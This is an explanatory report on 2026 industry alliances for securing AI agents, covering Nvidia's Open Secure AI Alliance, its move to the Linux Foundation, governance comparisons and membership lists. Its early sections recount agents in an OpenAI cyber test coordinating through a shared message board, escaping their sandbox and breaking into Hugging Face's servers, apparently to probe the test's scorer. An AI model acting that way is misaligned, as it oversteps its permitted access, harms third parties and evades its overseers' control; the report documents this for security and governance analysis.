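# Industry alliances for securing autonomous AI agents: members, shared sandboxes and the role of hardware vendors

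## Why are companies forming alliances over AI agents?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model takes actions through tools, such as running code or calling web services, over many steps. During 2026 technology companies began working together to make agents safer to run, mostly by sharing software and pooling reports of what goes wrong. The chip maker Nvidia announced one large group, the Open Secure AI Alliance (the Alliance), on 27 July 2026. CNA reported that the launch came days after the public learned of a break-in by OpenAI's agents. In September the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (Linux Foundation, 2026). The Open Agent Safety Platform, which followed on 28 September, is Nvidia's own product, separate from the Alliance. It joins an open-source sandbox to a monitor that runs only on Nvidia hardware.

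### The parts of an agent

A coding agent assigned to fix a bug opens the source files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps for hours. To do this, it has a login to the code repository and a connection to the company's network. If it goes wrong, it can delete the repository or copy it to a stranger's server, whereas a chatbot that goes wrong produces bad text. GitLab, whose platform programmers use to store and test code, treats its agents as privileged actors for this reason. According to GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), each agent runs with its own identity, a restricted set of tools and a record of its actions that people can audit.

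The model is only one part of an agent. It takes in text and produces text, some of which is a request to open a file or run a test. The harness is the software around the model that gives it context (such as a bug report and the relevant files), passes its requests to the machine and keeps records. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* compares the model to the agent's brain and the harness to the body that uses tools. The model and the harness may come from different companies.

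A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks, programs and credentials an agent can reach. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. A coding agent's sandbox might hold a copy of one project and the programs that test it, with no access to the payroll database. A machine-readable policy lists what the agent may and may not do, and the runtime, the software layer that runs the agent, enforces it. Few sandboxes are completely sealed. A coding agent has to download the software packages its project depends on, so its sandbox needs a connection for them, and the restrictions on a connection of this kind failed at OpenAI in July.

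Anyone may read, change and redistribute open-source software under a public licence. If a company's harness and sandbox are open source, its engineers can look for security flaws in them and fix any they find. Others can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. With a closed model, the company sends its requests to the provider's servers, and the provider decides which to refuse. Chris Wright, chief technology officer of the software company Red Hat, points out that harnesses, sandboxes and ordinary application layers are software engineering, whatever model they run. Firms that have never trained a large model therefore already know how to build most of the parts, which partly explains why they want a say in agent security.

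### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally restrict its models from dangerous cyber work so that it could see their full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work in isolation from one another. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study risks from AI systems, explains that some tasks had no legitimate solution, a defect the test's developers had not intended.

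The trouble had started by May, when agents in training runs left notes for one another in a shared internal service. An OpenAI team noticed this kind of messaging and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), described these events as missed warnings, which seems fair because OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

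On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July, METR and Redwood estimate, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Agents also reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*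 (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face's technical timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. By then the agents had a general method for producing flags, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their score. METR and Redwood's account probably deserves more weight, because they had some 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the purpose from the outside. However, they warn that the volume of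 material forced them to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and the company disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who the attacker was or which model was involved. It also reported the breach to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials within the company's systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model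 vetted and ready, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity in its own research systems led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its part in the incident public on 21 July.

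### What one company cannot do alone

When an AI agent causes harm, the victim is often someone other than its operator. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no means of strengthening OpenAI's sandbox. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It said the strict controls it imposed afterwards came "at the cost of research velocity". A company that bears the full burden of a tighter sandbox but gets only part of the benefit will tend to build a looser one than everyone affected would choose together. Shared tools reduce that burden, but they don't settle who pays when an agent does damage. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026), published in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software firm Exabeam, wants the industry to agree on liability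 rules for such cases.

Another reason for alliances is to share the lessons of accidents. Wright complains that companies have so far investigated AI security incidents internally and kept the findings to themselves. The July case only partly supports him, because OpenAI published at length and invited outside investigators. But its technical report came out on 26 August, about three months after the first sightings by its staff in May, and Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding details in the meantime. The outside inquiry also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The three investigators from METR and Redwood had six days on the premises and a range of dates that OpenAI had set, and the earlier incidents in training fell outside their remit. They stand by their conclusions, but say they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators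 in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting. An industry has a weak basis for learning from accidents if investigators have to consider whether they will be invited again.

Companies can share lessons without founding a new body. On the day Nvidia announced the Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance, an older and unrelated group, released a first post-mortem of the breach, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed it, according to the document. The Cloud Security Alliance had to write it a month before OpenAI published its full account. Defenders already had a place to meet, but they lacked early evidence from OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the breach.

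The third argument for working together is that it could reduce duplicated effort. Nvidia's list of what Alliance members have built shows that Capital One, Cloudflare, Visa and Wiz each have agent systems for finding flaws in code, and Microsoft has one too. All five companies have built tools for much the same job. Nvidia presents the list as a show of strength, and some variety is useful because two tools with different blind spots catch more flaws than one. But a bank such as Capital One probably gains little by maintaining its own. The list provides less evidence about containment, which failed in July, because these tools search for weaknesses and don't confine agents.

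SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identifies the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but recommends measures that security staff have recommended for years: isolate whatever executes code, give each account as few rights as possible and let credentials expire quickly. OpenAI agrees that these fundamentals still hold, but argues that a group of agents can find one forgotten misconfiguration at machine speed in an otherwise sound system, so defenders need several independent layers and have to keep testing them. Few companies outside the largest could afford to build and test such defences from scratch, which is a better reason for sharing the work than any claim that the attacks themselves are new.

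### Openness and the politics of standards

The Alliance draws a more specific lesson from the breach, that defenders need open models and open tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the founding statement, uses Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 as its main example and credits the model with helping to "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face claimed less, saying that the model analysed the log and listing separately the steps that shut the attacker out. After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models for security work. That would deal with the blocked requests without an open model, provided that the vetting happens before the emergency. It would not keep an attacker's data and a victim's passwords on the victim's own machines, so the case for an open-weight model looks solid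 on that point.

Openness also helps attackers. Gene Moody, field CTO at the security firm Action1, told Muncaster that once someone runs a model in isolation on local hardware, they can remove its safety controls like any other layer of software. Nvidia acknowledges the risk but argues that closed weights don't stop determined attackers either.

John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, doubts the motives behind many of the new AI security initiatives. He told Muncaster that in many cases "they're trying to establish industry standards before governments step in". He gave no evidence about any particular initiative, but the Alliance's own papers show a wish to influence regulation as well as to build better defences. Its founding statement has a section for policymakers that warns against blanket restrictions on open frontier AI, and it appeared three days after Nvidia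 and others signed a public letter urging support for open-weight models. According to Muncaster, the Trump administration was then considering whether to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. Motive hardly matters for shared software, because anyone can read and test the code, but it matters more for voluntary incident-reporting rules, because companies that already have their own scheme can point to it when a legislature proposes a compulsory one.

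## How are these alliances set up and governed?

### From Nvidia's launch to the Linux Foundation

The Alliance launched on 27 July with nearly 40 organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, published the same day, lists the Foundation as an inaugural partner alongside Nvidia, Adobe, Capital One, Cisco and others. According to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the Foundation then saw its role as providing a neutral environment for competitors to work on shared infrastructure.

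By 4 August Nvidia counted more than 120 member organisations, three times as many as eight days earlier. That day the Alliance also produced its first joint work, a draft of SAFE, a scheme for reporting AI security incidents confidentially. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation published the text as a request for comments, which lets outsiders criticise a draft before anyone adopts it. The Foundation was therefore doing some of the Alliance's administration a month before it took the group over.

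Nvidia ran the Open Secure AI Alliance for about five weeks before handing it to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, the date that Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) gives for the Foundation's first announcement. The Foundation issued a formal press release on 14 September. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) finds it "a little troubling" when a single company largely directs an industry consortium, and asks why Nvidia didn't choose a neutral home at the outset. His editor, Alan Shimel, had called for a neutral home in the summer. A plausible reason is speed, because collecting company names for an announcement is quicker than negotiating rules with 40 legal departments.

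Since the move, the Linux Foundation has decided who can join. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, described the process at the Open Source Summit in Prague in October, when he was asked whether the Alliance was only a symbolic gesture and why OpenAI had not joined. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that he said the Foundation had a queue of "hundreds and hundreds of companies" to vet, and that some organisations might be unwelcome. He cited the number of participants as a sign of the Alliance's standing. The long queue shows that companies want to be on the list, but they would want that even if membership were free and committed them to nothing. Weatherford conceded that market pressures will always make some members ask whether sharing is good for their business.

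Vetting fits awkwardly with the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, which describes the Alliance as open to industry, researchers and government partners. Vetting adds little where the product is public code, since a rejected applicant can download it anyway. It makes more sense if members will handle confidential reports about security failures. However, Weatherford gave no criteria in Tech.eu's account, and applicants who don't know the criteria can't tell whether they were rejected for failing a security check or because an existing member disliked them.

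### The missing charter

The Cloud Security Alliance, which wrote the early post-mortem of the July breach, criticised Nvidia's coalition for launching without a charter, a board, workstreams or a timetable. The Alliance has some stake in this, because it convenes corporate security chiefs for similar work, but the things it asked for have practical uses. A charter sets out what a joint project is for and who can change its rules, which a company will want to know before lending engineers. The company will also want to know who controls the budget (usually a board) and which team is working on what. A timetable lets outsiders notice when work has stalled.

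Some groups have these things from the start. At its launch, the Coalition for Secure AI, which Nvidia also helped found, announced a governing board to manage its agenda and a steering committee of technical experts, according to Security MEA's *Tech Companies Set up Coalition For Secure AI*. So the gaps in July weren't inevitable, though they may have resulted from launching quickly.

The SAFE draft was a partial answer, giving the Alliance one proposed working group and a public repository on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* invites anyone to open issues there or submit pull requests, which are proposed edits to the text. This openness lets critics who aren't members object publicly, but someone with the right access must accept each edit before it enters the text. A charter would normally specify who has that access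 and what happens when members disagree about an edit.

The move to the Linux Foundation was a second response, and it is harder to assess. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* quotes the Foundation's promise that the group will progress faster under its "neutral governance". Campus Technology reports that the new governance model is meant to support collaboration across vendors, platforms and industries. Both articles describe aims, but a prospective member would also need to see the governance procedures.

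On 2 September, the Alliance's home page had no charter, membership tiers, fees, or list of board or technical committee members, so readers couldn't learn from it who has a vote or whether voting requires a fee. Its "join" button leads to an enrolment form on the Linux Foundation's membership system. The form suggests that members sign an agreement, which may well contain some of these terms.

The home page has a Linux Foundation copyright notice and a trademark notice that refers readers to the Foundation's rules on trademark use. The Foundation therefore probably controls the name and the website, although neither notice mentions a transfer from Nvidia.

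The code has no single owner, because much of what the Alliance presents as its open defence stack consists of projects that already had owners and rules before July. Nvidia's founding statement gives several examples. Hugging Face has offered the PyTorch Foundation Safetensors, a file format that stores a model's weights without letting hidden code run when someone opens the file. Hewlett Packard Enterprise contributes to SPIFFE/SPIRE, a framework that gives software services and agents an identity that others can check cryptographically. IBM and Red Hat distribute digitally signed patches through a service called Lightwell. An Alliance charter could govern new joint work such as SAFE, but these existing projects would presumably keep their current rules.

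### How a neutral host works

A neutral host is a non-profit body that holds a project's assets and rules so that no single company does. If Nvidia had kept the Alliance's web address, GitHub account and the right to its name, it could have closed the site, changed the admission rules or removed a rival chip maker. That rival would have had good reason not to assign its best engineers to the project. Once the host holds those assets, Nvidia needs the host's cooperation to do any of this. On the day of the move, Vaughan-Nichols predicted that companies would contribute code, research and operating experience more readily because they no longer needed to see the Alliance as an Nvidia programme.

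The Linux Foundation has standard legal forms for its projects. In the agreements for two of them, companies join what the Foundation calls a directed fund. Under the agreement for the Confidential Computing Consortium, which works on ways to protect data while a computer is processing it, the fund's purpose is to "raise, budget and spend funds" for open-source and open-standards projects. The governing board can amend the fund's charter only with the Foundation's approval, so a group of members that gained control of the board could not rewrite the rules alone.

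The code is held separately from the fund. Under the Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* for OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, the fund supports a "technical project", which is a legal compartment of a company called LF Projects, LLC. Companies pay for seats on the board that sets the budget, but a seat doesn't automatically bring authority over which changes go into the software. Engineers on such projects usually earn that authority by working on the software.

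Money counts most in the allocation of board seats. Under a 2024 version of its charter, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, had two main classes of corporate member. Each Premier member could appoint its own representative to the governing board, while General members elected one representative for every ten of them, up to a maximum of three. If the Alliance adopted this formula for 120 members and 20 of them joined at the Premier level, those 20 would have 20 seats and the other 100 would share three. The Alliance may have chosen something quite different, but this kind of clause determines whether a small security firm has any influence, and "neutral governance" is compatible with either outcome.

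All three documents also require a company to join the Linux Foundation before it can join the fund or the OpenSSF. This is a formality for a large corporation but could be an obstacle for a university group or a five-person start-up. The Alliance says it wants researchers to participate, so it may need less demanding requirements for them.

The host, the Linux Foundation, depends on corporate money. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia was not among the donors, and several of them compete with one another. The Foundation would risk a good deal of income if it ran one of its projects for Nvidia's benefit, and that risk probably protects its neutrality better than any statement of principle. The same dependence gives it little reason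 to be strict with its members as a group.

### What the host leaves to its members

A host's rules apply only to the shared project, not to members' own products. GitLab announced on 19 October that it had joined the Alliance, and describes its membership as an extension of work it already does in the open. It cites its AI Gateway, a service with public source code through which its customers reach AI models. The announcement does not transfer the gateway to the Alliance, so GitLab can still change it, charge for it or withdraw it. The same holds for Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, since the Alliance's change of host gave the Linux Foundation no say in how the Platform works or what hardware it needs.

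Hosts also pay for less of the work than their budgets might suggest. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) charges its members annual dues, which CoSAI's *Join Us* says cover technical administration, intellectual property management, collaboration tools, events and similar services, but the engineers who write the guidance are mostly paid by their own employers. A company that assigns six people to a working group will shape the result more than one that sends one person to a monthly call, even if each company has a single vote. Five firms led the drafting of SAFE, while more than 100 others were members.

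One exception is the $12.5 million in grants that went to OpenSSF and a sister project, Alpha-Omega, to manage on behalf of open-source software generally. Pooled money can fund work on code that no member would maintain for its own sake, but it depends on willing donors.

The founder may also keep speaking for the group. When reporters asked in October why OpenAI was absent, Nvidia's Weatherford answered, and he explained the Alliance's origins by referring to talk in Washington about new AI laws. "At Nvidia we're trying to get in front of this conversation," he told Tech.eu. A host can control the use of a coalition's name and logo, but it has no practical way to prevent a large member from citing the coalition in its own arguments with legislators.

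### How other bodies do it

The Alliance joined many existing groups, including CoSAI, a project of the non-profit standards body OASIS. CoSAI separates payment from participation more sharply than most. Any developer can take part in its technical work for free. Each paying sponsor gets a seat on the governing board with one vote per organisation, a say in appointing the technical steering committee, and a vote on whether to approve specifications. In April 2025 CoSAI charged Premier sponsors $70,000 a year. Other sponsors paid according to size, from $2,600 for a firm with fewer than ten employees to $31,500 for one with 2,000 or more. CoSAI publishes both its fees and what sponsors get for them, which the Alliance's home page omits.

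Voting rules don't fully explain who leads, because large firms can spare senior staff for leadership posts even when each organisation has one vote. The two chairs of CoSAI's governing board come from Google and Cisco, and the two chairs of its technical committee come from IBM and Anthropic. All four companies were among the founding sponsors.

OpenSSF is broader, covering the security of all kinds of open-source software. Its *Organizational Structure Overview* describes a technical side whose meetings and records are open to the public. Working groups produce guides, specifications and teaching material, projects produce software, and special interest groups take on specific tasks other than programming. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* lists a secure coding guide for Python and a set of resources on the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act among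 OpenSSF's achievements in one quarter of 2026. That quarter, OpenSSF also took in an automated system for finding and repairing software flaws that debuted in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

Akrites is the initiative most similar to the Alliance in timing and purpose. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 25 June, a month before Nvidia's announcement, with about 20 organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. AI tools have made it easier to find flaws in widely used open-source programs, and a volunteer who maintains such a program may receive several reports of the same flaw from different companies. Akrites sets up a shared response team and a standard disclosure procedure so that somebody fixes each flaw before attackers learn about it. Its task is narrower than the Alliance's, which also covers the design of agents and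 their sandboxes.

| Body | Founder | Host | Who votes | Who pays | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Alliance | Nvidia, July 2026 | Linux Foundation, since September 2026 | No rules on its home page | No fees on its home page | SAFE draft; members' open-source security tools |
| CoSAI | 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | OASIS | Sponsors, one vote per organisation | Sponsors, by size and tier | Guidance from four workstreams |
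| OpenSSF | Linux Foundation | Linux Foundation | Each Premier member's appointee, plus up to three representatives of General members | Corporate members and grant donors | Guides, coding standards and security software |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation with about 20 organisations, June 2026 | Linux Foundation | Unclear | Unclear | Shared response team and disclosure procedure |

The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up themselves in 2023 for companies that build the most advanced AI models. Such a small group can probably agree on things faster than an open coalition with hundreds of applicants. But it can't reassure outsiders as a host does, because the firms whose conduct is at issue also run the group.

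### Overlap and attempts at coordination

The alliances share many members. Nine of CoSAI's 14 founding sponsors were also among the first members of Akrites, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco belong to CoSAI, Akrites and the Alliance. CoSAI and the Alliance also cover some of the same subjects. One of CoSAI's four workstreams develops secure design patterns for agents, and the Alliance's home page lists agent identity, policy, enforcement and containment as layers of its stack. A company that follows both could get two sets of advice on how to confine the same agent.

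The Linux Foundation is partly responsible for the crowding. On 17 June, a week before Akrites, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Appia writes specifications that let an assessor check whether an AI system meets international standards. The specifications are modular, so a firm that builds a product on someone else's model can reuse the model maker's evidence and assess only its own part. The Linux Foundation also hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, which had more than 200 members by July according to OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells technology for running AI on protected hardware. With the Alliance, the Linux Foundation took on three new bodies concerned with AI and security or trust in less than three months.

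OPAQUE, a smaller firm, joined both Appia and the Agentic AI Foundation in July. It intends to offer the foundation its specifications for agent governance, which grew out of its work on agent identity and on enforcing policy while an agent runs. The Alliance also claims these subjects as part of its remit. If OPAQUE's specifications succeed in the foundation while the Alliance's members settle on others, the Linux Foundation could end up hosting two competing standards for the same problem. Open-source communities often let users choose between competing projects, but that works less well for security standards because agents from different companies have to recognise one another's credentials and permissions.

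Some overlap between these bodies is useful because companies that disagree about policy in one can still repair software together in another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the Alliance's list of members, but they work with Nvidia in Akrites and CoSAI. If there had been only one body, a dispute over open-weight models might have kept these companies from working together at all.

Before the Alliance existed, representatives of eight initiatives met in Washington on 21 April 2026 and agreed to coordinate under the name Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination, or MOSAIC. They were led by Rob van der Veer, founder of the OWASP AI Exchange, a project that collects guidance on AI security. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* names CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and the American standards agency NIST among the founders. According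 to MOSAIC, organisations face several frameworks with overlapping advice and inconsistent terms, so they put off decisions or have to redo work later.

MOSAIC deliberately keeps its structure light. Participants share their plans and drafts through GitHub, set up no new committees and remain fully independent. This made it easy for eight organisations to agree in one afternoon and for a government agency to take part alongside industry groups. It also means MOSAIC can point out contradictions between guides but can't require their authors to resolve them. This kind of coordination works best for vocabulary and for topics no guide covers yet, where no one has to give up finished work.

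OpenSSF has since joined MOSAIC, as the Linux Foundation reported in *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* on 9 November 2026. This connects the Alliance to MOSAIC indirectly, because the Alliance promises on its home page to collaborate with OpenSSF on shared standards. The connection is thin, since a draft such as SAFE would reach the other standard-writers this way only if someone in OpenSSF passed it on. A seat of its own in MOSAIC would put its drafts in front of the Cloud Security Alliance, the Alliance's sharpest critic on governance.

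## Who has joined, and who has stayed out?

Nvidia's published list of Alliance members is easy to confuse with the list of partners it named when it released the Platform on 28 September. The summary of Nvidia's press release on the Platform names 18 companies, 14 of which also belong to the Alliance. The other four are Anthropic, the robot maker Figure, the bank JPMorganChase and Scale AI, which builds AI systems for companies and governments.

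### How the lists differ

| Firm | Alliance member at launch, 27 July 2026 | On the Alliance list of 25 October 2026 | Named Platform partner, 28 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes, founder | Yes | Owner of the Platform |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No, joined on 4 August | Yes | No |
| Google | No | No | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| OpenAI | No | No | No, but reportedly works on OpenShell |
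| Anthropic | No | No | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AMD | No | No | No |
| Intel | Unclear | Yes | No, but OpenShell can run on its chips |
| Arm | No | No | No, but OpenShell can run on its chips |
| IBM and Red Hat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cisco | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The launch column has to be reconstructed because Nvidia kept editing the post announcing the Alliance. By 25 October, the post described all 122 listed organisations as "inaugural partners", including Amazon, which Nvidia had introduced on 4 August as one of the newest members. News reports from July are a better guide to the founders. Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* names IBM, Red Hat, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA, Along with Other Top Companies* adds SpaceXAI.

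The July reports give different membership totals. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* lists 27 founding members, while StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* gives more than 35 and Linuxiac gives more than 40. Reporters may have read Nvidia's post at different times.

StorageReview and Muncaster both name Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as absent in July. The table also lists Meta, AMD and Arm as absent then, because they aren't on the October list and it would probably have made news if a founder that large had left. Intel's status in July is less clear. It is on the October list, which is about as long as the membership Nvidia claimed on 4 August, so Intel had probably joined by that August date.

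If the October list is accurate, the Alliance has hardly grown since early August, even though Nvidia's Mark Weatherford spoke of hundreds of companies waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. But the list may be out of date. GitLab announced on 19 October that it had joined, and it was still not listed six days later.

The total also counts some corporate groups twice. Microsoft owns GitHub, IBM owns Red Hat, and Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September. Google itself is not a member, but the security firm Wiz, which Google agreed to buy in 2025, is.

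### What a listing means

Joining the Alliance can mean little more than agreeing with its founding statement. Arcade.dev, a small firm that works on how agents log in to other software and get permission to act there, says it joined because the Alliance's premise matches what it has always argued. It words that premise almost exactly as Nvidia's founding statement does: "Real AI safety and security depend on the full agent stack". Arcade.dev calls itself a founding partner, but it also says the group already has more than 120 companies. Appearing beside Microsoft and Cisco is good publicity for a small firm, which was probably part of the attraction.

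Some members do much more. Nvidia's founding statement and its post of 4 August together describe contributions from 22 members besides Nvidia itself, fewer than one in five. More contributions were on the way, according to Nvidia, so the share may be higher by now. But the word "contribution" covers very unequal things:

- Amazon offers Cedar, an open-source language for writing exact rules about what an agent may do.
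- Uber has published key components of a system that reconstructs an agent's actions from the first instruction to the outcome. Uber runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.
- Cisco's DefenseClaw adds a layer of automated security on top of OpenShell, and Okta is developing examples of how agents in OpenShell sandboxes can log in to company applications.
- Akamai supplies findings from its reports on internet attacks.
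- CrowdStrike is adapting a small Nvidia model to write search queries for its own log-analysis product, and has published research on using such a model to sort security alerts.

Uber's and Amazon's code could save another company months of work. CrowdStrike's queries mainly help its own customers, though the research may be useful to others. Each of these six firms counts as one member, the same as a firm that has only filled in the form.

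The figure for the Platform is even less precise. Nvidia's press release says that over 100 organisations are "working with" the Platform's technologies. CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents* reported this as more than 100 organisations using the Platform. Financiarul's *OpenAI nu a intrat în consorțiul Nvidia cu peste 100 de companii*, a Romanian report based on the technology news site TechCrunch, describes a consortium and a commitment that OpenAI did not publicly sign, but the press release contains no pledge. The release also says that organisations can deploy whichever elements they need, so the figure may count a firm that has tried OpenShell on one server the same as one that has bought the whole system.

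SAP, the German business software company, has one of the more demanding roles. Nvidia describes OpenShell as the security layer for all of SAP's agents, and SAP's engineers help design OpenShell and contribute code to it. A serious flaw in OpenShell would expose SAP's customers, so SAP has a strong reason to look for flaws. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging service, Slack, so that staff can approve or refuse an agent's request for more permissions. SpaceXAI uses the Platform for its Grok models and for Cursor, a coding agent.

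Other partners mostly sell or distribute the Platform. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro are among the suppliers whose AI infrastructure supports it, and Canonical, SUSE and Red Hat are building it into their operating systems. But a server maker can support a product without having examined how well it confines an agent. The press release gives no specific task for the consultancies Accenture, Deloitte and EY.

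Anthropic is listed for a product integration. Its Claude Managed Agents service runs the agent loop, the cycle in which the model chooses an action and reads the result, on a different server from the sandboxes where the work happens. Business customers can now use OpenShell and Nvidia's BlueField processors to control what the agent reaches through those sandboxes. The release does not mention Anthropic using the Platform to test its own unreleased models, the setting in which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. The integration also does not require Anthropic to share the Alliance's views on open models.

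Hugging Face has also contributed code. Financiarul reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, described a function that detects and stops agents when they misuse websites they have permission to visit. Hugging Face has relevant experience as the victim of the July breach, but Nvidia now owns it, so its support can't count as an outside endorsement.

Akrites, the Linux Foundation's project for repairing open-source software, requires a larger commitment from its members. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), founding members commit engineers, security expertise and funding, so the 20 or so founders may contribute more work than a much longer list of members would. For the Alliance and the Platform, the engineers each firm assigns, the code that other firms adopt and the number of agents that run under the controls would be better measures than the number of members.

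### OpenAI's place

ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* notes that OpenAI is not among the Platform's supporters, but The Free Press Journal's *'People Need To Have Confidence In AI'* says that both Nvidia and OpenAI describe OpenAI as involved. According to Financiarul, TechCrunch reported that the two firms are working together on agent security, including on OpenShell, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company supports Nvidia's work.

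These accounts are compatible because OpenShell is open source, so OpenAI can help improve it without lending its name to Nvidia's launch. OpenAI is best described as a technical collaborator on OpenShell, not a named partner in the Platform or a member of the Alliance. It is unclear from the reports whether its engineers write code, review designs or pass on lessons from July, contributions that would differ greatly in value.

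According to Financiarul, OpenAI also has its own consortium for exchanging cybersecurity information, called Defense Factory, whose backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Google. Google is on neither of Nvidia's lists, while Amazon also belongs to the Alliance.

### Why the others stayed out

The absent companies have given almost no reasons. Muncaster wrote at the launch that it was not clear why Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing. In its later statement of support, OpenAI didn't say why it stayed off the Platform's list, and the coverage contains no explanation from Google, Meta, AMD or Arm. The explanations in circulation are journalists' inferences, and they fit some companies better than others.

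One possible reason for OpenAI's absence is a wish to appear independent. OhmyNews' *빅테크 뭉친 엔비디아 'AI 보안 동맹'...오픈AI만 빠진 이유*, a Korean report, cites TechCrunch's view that OpenAI sees safety as a chance to show leadership apart from Nvidia, one of its main investors. OhmyNews connects this to OpenAI's plans to go public, since investors might pay more for a company that appears independent. Defense Factory is consistent with this explanation, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

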